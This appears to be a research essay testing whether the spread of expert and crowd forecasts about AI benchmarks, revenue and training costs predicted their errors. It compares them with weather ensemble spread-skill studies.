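In 2017, Grace and colleagues expected the near-term milestones in their survey to show how reliable individual experts are. Enough AI forecasts from that survey and later ones can now be checked against outcomes to compare spread with error. The forecasts are in years, percentages and dollars, so comparing them first requires a common scale.

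### One scale for dates, scores and money

The table below gives each miss as a factor. For revenue and training costs, this is the larger of the two numbers, forecast or outcome, divided by the smaller. For milestones, it is the same ratio between the expected and actual waiting times, so if experts expected AI to do a task in ten years and it took five, the miss is 2.

Benchmark scores have a ceiling, so the table compares the shares of problems left unsolved. A forecast of 88% leaves 12% unsolved and an outcome of 80.9% leaves 19.1%, a miss of 1.6. RE-Bench has no 100% mark. Its ceiling here is 1.82, the average of the theoretical maximum scores on its seven tasks, which Epoch AI calculates. (Some respondents forecast more than that.)

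The last column divides the logarithm of the miss by half the width of the middle half of the forecasts, also in logarithms. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) gives a median of 65.73% from 15 forecasters, with quartiles of 51.98% and 78.45%. The outcome was 40.7%. The unsolved shares are therefore 34.27% for the median, 48.02% and 21.55% for the quartiles, and 59.3% for the outcome:

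$$\frac{\ln(59.3/34.27)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(48.02/21.55)}=\frac{0.548}{0.401}\approx 1.4 .$$

If outcomes behaved like one more forecast from the same panel, this scaled error would be below 1 about half the time. "Fast" means AI progress, revenue or spending ran ahead of the median forecast, and "slow" means it fell behind. A dash marks a figure the organisers did not publish.

| Question | Forecasters and date | Horizon (years) | Median | Middle half | Outcome | Miss | Scaled error |
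|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | Researchers, 2016 | 3 | 2019 | 2018–2021 | 2019 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Group images | Researchers, 2016 | 4.5 | 2020.5 | 2019–2022.5 | 2021 | 1.1 slow | 0.3 |
| School essay | Researchers, 2016 | 7 | 2023 | 2020–2026 | 2023 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Transcribe speech | Researchers, 2016 | 10 | 2026 | 2021–2026 | 2022 | 1.7 fast | 1.5 |
| Explain game moves | Researchers, 2016 | 10 | 2026 | 2019–2036 | 2022 | 1.7 fast | 0.5 |
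| Python code | Researchers, 2016 | 10 | 2026 | 2021–2031 | 2021 | 2.0 fast | 1.3 |
| Atari games | Researchers, 2016 | 10 | 2026 | 2021–2030 | 2020 | 2.5 fast | 1.8 |
| Putnam contest | Researchers, 2016 | 35 | 2051 | 2027–2081 | 2025 | 3.9 fast | 1.5 |
| Publishable theorems | Researchers, 2016 | 50 | 2066 | 2036–2066 | 2026 | 5.0 fast | 3.5 |
| MATH | Hypermind, 2021 | 0.8 | 12.7% | – | 50.3% | 1.8 fast | – |
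| MMLU | Hypermind, 2021 | 0.8 | 57.1% | – | 67.5% | 1.3 fast | – |
| Video recognition | Hypermind, 2021 | 0.8 | 73.0% | – | 75.3% | 1.1 fast | – |
| Altered images | Hypermind, 2021 | 0.8 | 70.4% | – | 66.6% | 1.1 slow | – |
| MATH | Hypermind, 2022 | 0.9 | 64.1% | – | 69.6% | 1.2 fast | – |
| MMLU | Hypermind, 2022 | 0.9 | 72.5% | – | 86.4% | 2.0 fast | – |
| Largest training run | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2.2 | $35 million | – | at least $191 million | at least 5.5 fast | – |
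| RE-Bench | AI 2025 survey | 1 | 1.1 | – | 1.13 | 1.0 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | AI 2025 survey | 1 | 88% | – | 80.9% | 1.6 slow | – |
| Cybench | AI 2025 survey | 1 | 62% | – | 82% | 2.1 fast | – |
| OSWorld | AI 2025 survey | 1 | 60% | – | 72.6% | 1.5 fast | – |
| FrontierMath | AI 2025 survey | 1 | 40% | – | 40.7% | 1.0 | – |
| Company revenue | AI 2025 survey | 1 | $16 billion | – | $30.4 billion | 1.9 fast | – |
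| FrontierMath | Metaculus, early 2025 | 0.9 | 65.7% | 52.0–78.5% | 40.7% | 1.7 slow | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Metaculus, early 2025 | 0.9 | 94.2% | 90.5–96.9% | 80.9% | 3.3 slow | 2.1 |
| Company revenue | Metaculus, early 2025 | 0.9 | $18.2 billion | $13.8–26.2 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.7 fast | 1.6 |
| Largest training run | Metaculus | – | $128 million | $60–214 million | $178 million | 1.4 fast | 0.5 |
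| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | LEAP experts, late 2025 | 1.1 | 14% | – | at least 33% | at least 1.3 fast | – |

For milestones, the horizon is the median expected wait. The Metaculus ranges come from pooled forecasts, which include each forecaster's stated uncertainty as well as the disagreement between forecasters. If the ranges measured only disagreement, the scaled errors for those rows would be larger. The last training-run figures come from Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, which uses a slightly lower cost estimate than Stanford's.

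The size of an error depends on the scale used. In percentage points, the scaled error for SWE-bench would be 4.2 instead of 2.1. Counting unsolved problems also makes errors at low scores look small. For example, Hypermind's first MATH forecast gets a smaller factor than its second MMLU forecast, although the actual MATH score was four times the predicted one.

Some outcomes are uncertain too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. A model can't get credit for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong, so the score at the end of 2025 may have understated what the models could do.

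### Size, direction and horizon

In the 13 rows with a published range, the errors were about as large as the spread implied. The outcome fell within the middle half seven times, and we would expect six or seven. The root-mean-square scaled error was 1.55, compared with 1.48 for a bell curve. The match was closer for milestones than for the Metaculus questions, where only one outcome in four fell within the middle half.

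This result would not hold if the blanks were filled in. The upper limit on the Hypermind forecasters' disagreement in 2021 implies a scaled error of at least 16 for MATH and at least about 2.9 for MMLU. Adding those two rows would triple the typical scaled error to at least 4.6, almost entirely because of MATH.

Wider relative spreads went with somewhat larger misses, but the link was weak. The rank correlation across the 13 rows is 0.27. With so few rows, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.7, even if all the rows were independent.

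Errors within a survey tended to point in the same direction. The 2016 milestones and the LEAP question can't be counted here, because they could be scored by now only if AI progress was fast enough. Of the 15 other misses larger than 5%, progress was faster than forecast in 11 and slower in four. If the questions were independent and both directions were equally likely, at least 11 of the 15 would be faster about 6% of the time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that AI capabilities have "consistently surprised experts for over a decade", but "consistently" is too strong, given the forecasts for SWE-bench and the Metaculus forecast for FrontierMath.

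The direction of the error also depends on who makes the forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public predictions about that year, finds that most overestimated progress in AI capabilities. Its author points out that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI soon. If one kind of forecaster is mostly too low and another mostly too high, the spread within each group doesn't show the error its members share.

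Among the nine milestones, the size of the miss correlates much more strongly with the horizon (rank correlation 0.93) than with the relative spread (about 0.4). With the horizon held constant, the correlation between spread and miss falls to 0.06. But much of the horizon's stronger correlation comes from the cut-off date, because distant milestones can enter the table only with large misses.

How far ahead a forecast looked does not explain the size of its error across surveys. Several forecasts for less than a year ahead were off by a factor of two or more, as much as some forecasts of ten-year milestones. But some of these factors compare waiting times and others compare shares of unsolved problems, and halving one may not be as surprising as halving the other.

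### How many independent results there are

The 27 rows contain far fewer than 27 independent results. Three outcomes appear twice because two groups forecast the same quantity, and the two training-run rows are closely related. Results on different benchmarks can also depend on the same model. In 2023, GPT-4 set the MMLU record, and *AI forecasting two years in* explains that the MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 trained further on mathematics. If OpenAI had finished GPT-4 six months later, both 2023 records would probably have been lower.

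The benchmarks in the AI 2025 survey overlap similarly. Epoch AI finds that scores on OSWorld and FrontierMath correlate strongly with scores on the other three, perhaps because all five reflect one general capability. Forecast errors need not be as strongly correlated as the scores. Progress was slower than expected on SWE-bench and faster than expected on Cybench, even though both involve programming.

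A standard formula gives a rough idea of the cost. If the errors on $n$ questions all have a correlation of $r$ with one another, their average contains about as much information as

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent questions. Six questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be worth only two, so adding another ten benchmarks to the survey would hardly help.

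The table contains about a dozen separate surprises, such as the rise of language models, the revenue boom of 2025 and the jump in training costs. Perhaps eight or nine of them are in rows with a published range.

### The weather yardstick

Meteorologists have long compared spread with error. For an ensemble forecast, they run a weather model several times with slightly different starting conditions, or with small changes to the model, and measure how far the runs diverge. They get new outcomes every day, so they can collect as many comparisons in a year or two as AI surveys could in decades.

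*Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (Scher and Messori, 2020) tested four ways of building such an ensemble from neural networks. The ensembles predicted pressure patterns about five kilometres up across the Northern Hemisphere, starting from every second day of 2017 and 2018, which gives about 365 forecasts. The correlation between spread and error was roughly 0.45 to 0.65, and it was similar for an established American ensemble based on the physics of the atmosphere.

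Even perfect knowledge of uncertainty would not produce a correlation of 1, so those correlations may look low even in a field with so much data. The American Meteorological Society's *Spread skill correlation* explains that the spread estimates the expected error, not the error in an individual case. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) therefore recommends comparing the correlation with its theoretical maximum.

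A study would need about 37 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.45 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 17 to detect a correlation of 0.65. AI surveys fall far short of 37. If each survey has six questions that together provide as much information as 1.7 independent ones, reaching 37 would take more than 20 surveys, and the events that surprised forecasters in one survey would have to be unrelated to those in the others.

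Even 37 questions are probably too few for AI. Scher and Messori average the spread and the error over a whole hemisphere, so some of the luck at individual places cancels out, but an AI question has only one outcome. In the earlier example where the spread always matches the true uncertainty, the correlation is only 0.39, so a study needs about 50 questions to detect it.

Small panels measure the spread poorly, so a study that uses them needs even more questions. With ten forecasters per question, the correlation in that example would fall to about 0.31, and the study would need about 80 questions. Weather ensembles have this problem too. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) examines forecasts several weeks ahead from the European weather centre ECMWF. The limited number of runs distorted the measured relation between spread and error even in a simulated test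 with a perfect model. Once this distortion is accounted for, the relation differs significantly from the expected one in only about 15% of the area.

The best AI-related data for testing whether wide spreads go with large errors may be the 38 resolved questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They cover AI, energy, biological weapons and nuclear weapons, so a single surprise could not determine most of the outcomes. But as the Forecasting Research Institute notes, many involved unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, so they would provide little evidence about large errors.

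Weather forecasters can also adjust the spread of their forecasts until it matches past errors, an advantage that more AI questions would not provide. Scher and Messori explain that one of ECMWF's methods for varying the starting conditions produces too little spread on its own, so the centre adds further variations chosen to grow quickly. Nobody can adjust a panel of experts this way, though an analyst could widen the panel's published range if there were a long record of its errors.

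Even after such tuning, a spread can be right on average but fail to show which forecasts are likely to have larger errors. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* found that statistical correction could make an ensemble's spread reliable, but might remove the information in how the spread changes from one forecast to the next.

Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, argue that spread should be most informative where it varies a lot, and when it is unusually large or small. This gives some reason to look at the extremes in AI surveys, but they are not reassuring, since the Putnam contest had the narrowest range of ten-year probabilities in the 2016 survey.

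### Spread as a fair proxy

Someone can think the spread is a fair measure of uncertainty without expecting it to predict each error. They may claim that outcomes scatter around the consensus about as widely as the experts' forecasts do, and that larger spreads go with larger errors on average.

The 2016 milestones are the best evidence from AI surveys that wider spreads went with larger errors. Six of the nine arrival dates fell within the middle half, though some of those dates depend on disputed verdicts. Among the 13 rows with published ranges, the median miss was a factor of 1.7 in the seven with narrower relative spreads and 2.2 in the six with wider ones. Outside AI expert surveys, the spread of American growth forecasts gave some indication of later errors, and panels of AI models disagreed more about prices that were harder to predict.

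But these results mostly suggest that the spread is better than no information. Volatility could explain much of the pattern in the price forecasts. For the AI milestones, little of the link between spread and error remained after we held the horizon constant. For the milestones in both the 2016 and 2019 surveys, spread and error moved together only about as often as we would expect by chance.

The FrontierMath forecasts are more direct evidence against this reading. OpenAI's o3 announcement seems to have widened the lower half of the spread while cutting the consensus error by two thirds.

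### Spread as a lower bound

A more cautious view is that disagreement among experts shows the minimum uncertainty a reader should have. Experts who disagree can't all be right, and something could also surprise all of them, which their disagreement wouldn't reflect. On this view, a wide spread is a reason to doubt the forecasts, but a narrow spread isn't enough reason to trust them.

The first MATH forecast, the 2025 revenue forecasts, the tournament's forecasts of training costs and the forecasts of American inflation in 2021 all fit this view. In each case the forecasts were much closer to one another than to the outcome.

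The revenue forecasts were so close together partly because respondents had the same information. Binksmith and colleagues gave them the same outdated figures for current revenue and OpenAI's projection that it would take in $11.6 billion in 2025. Given those figures, about $16 billion was a natural forecast for the three companies.

Forecasts with similar medians can still differ on the chance of an extreme result, as two forecasts of the 2024 score on MATH did. Steinhardt's median was 80.7%, and the median of the tournament's AI experts was 80%. But Steinhardt's 95th percentile was 97.5%, while theirs was 95%. A year later, Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance that the score would exceed 97.5% and a 15% chance that it would exceed 95%.

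The main objection is that some disagreement is noise, which averaging mostly removes. In Lahiri and Sheng's model, a typical forecaster's uncertainty is therefore at least as large as the disagreement, but the uncertainty of the consensus can be smaller.

Noise might have made the spread exceed the error in the poker and school essay forecasts, because both medians were exactly right although the researchers disagreed. But two accurate forecasts could also be luck, so they aren't enough to refute the lower bound. The LEAP panel's repeated forecasts of AI's impact are better evidence of noise, because many panelists revised their forecasts in opposite directions while the average hardly changed. But nobody will score that question, so we can't use it to measure how far noise made the spread exceed the error.

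For the narrow questions that have resolved, the lower-bound view fits better than the fair-proxy view because it explains both the reasonable performance of the 2016 spreads and the large errors that followed close agreement. It is also easier to satisfy, since an error of any size after a narrow spread is consistent with it.

### Spread from wording and assumptions

Forecasters may also give different numbers because they answer different questions or start from different assumptions. If so, the spread could stay wide even if everyone learned the same facts about AI.

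The 69-year gap between the task and occupation dates in the 2023 survey is the clearest case. The tournament's closing survey is another, and there the same people answered both questions. Hadshar reports that about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arise by the end of 2072. Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. Two extra years can hardly explain that difference, so much of it must come from how the survey worded the questions.

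Forecasts also depend on how the question defines advanced AI. The median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the world as profoundly. The median chance of "transformative AI" by the same year, defined by economic growth of more than 15% in a year, was only 3.75%. A survey that let each person choose between those definitions would produce a wide spread even if everyone expected the same future.

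Hadshar also separates the forecasters' inputs from their assumptions, using Ajeya Cotra's model of when developers could afford the computing needed to train transformative AI. With Cotra's forecasts of prices, spending and efficiency, the model gives a 46% chance of transformative AI by 2050. With the superforecasters' median forecasts instead, it gives about 20%. For 2070, the model gives about 35% with their forecasts, but their direct answer was 3.75%. Hadshar thinks the superforecasters would probably not accept the model's assumptions or all of Cotra's remaining inputs, especially the estimate of how much computing the training would need.

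Forecasters can start from different baselines even when a question is narrow. In the AI 2025 survey, the baseline for SWE-bench could be the original record of 55%, the 62% that models reached in December, or o3's reported 71.7%. The organisers did not count the o3 result because it allowed five attempts per problem. Epoch AI found that some of the lower forecasts relied on the 55% figure. That part of the spread came from the questionnaire's timing and had little to do with disagreement about how fast AI would improve.

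This reading works best for long-run questions that nobody can score yet, such as the date of human-level AI, and less well for the benchmarks and revenue. The Putnam question specified a real contest and a clear standard, but the middle half of the forecast dates still ran from 2027 to 2081. In the comparison of tasks and occupations, wording accounted for only about a quarter of the variance.

Treating wording and assumptions as one explanation for disagreement can hide an important difference. A reader learns nothing about the future from disagreement over what "AGI" means, and a better question would remove it. But disagreement about how AI companies will behave is real uncertainty for a reader who doesn't know which side is right. In the tournament, forecasters who based their estimates of training costs on what companies could afford came closer than those who started from current costs,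 so a reader would have learned more about that question from the disagreement than from the median.
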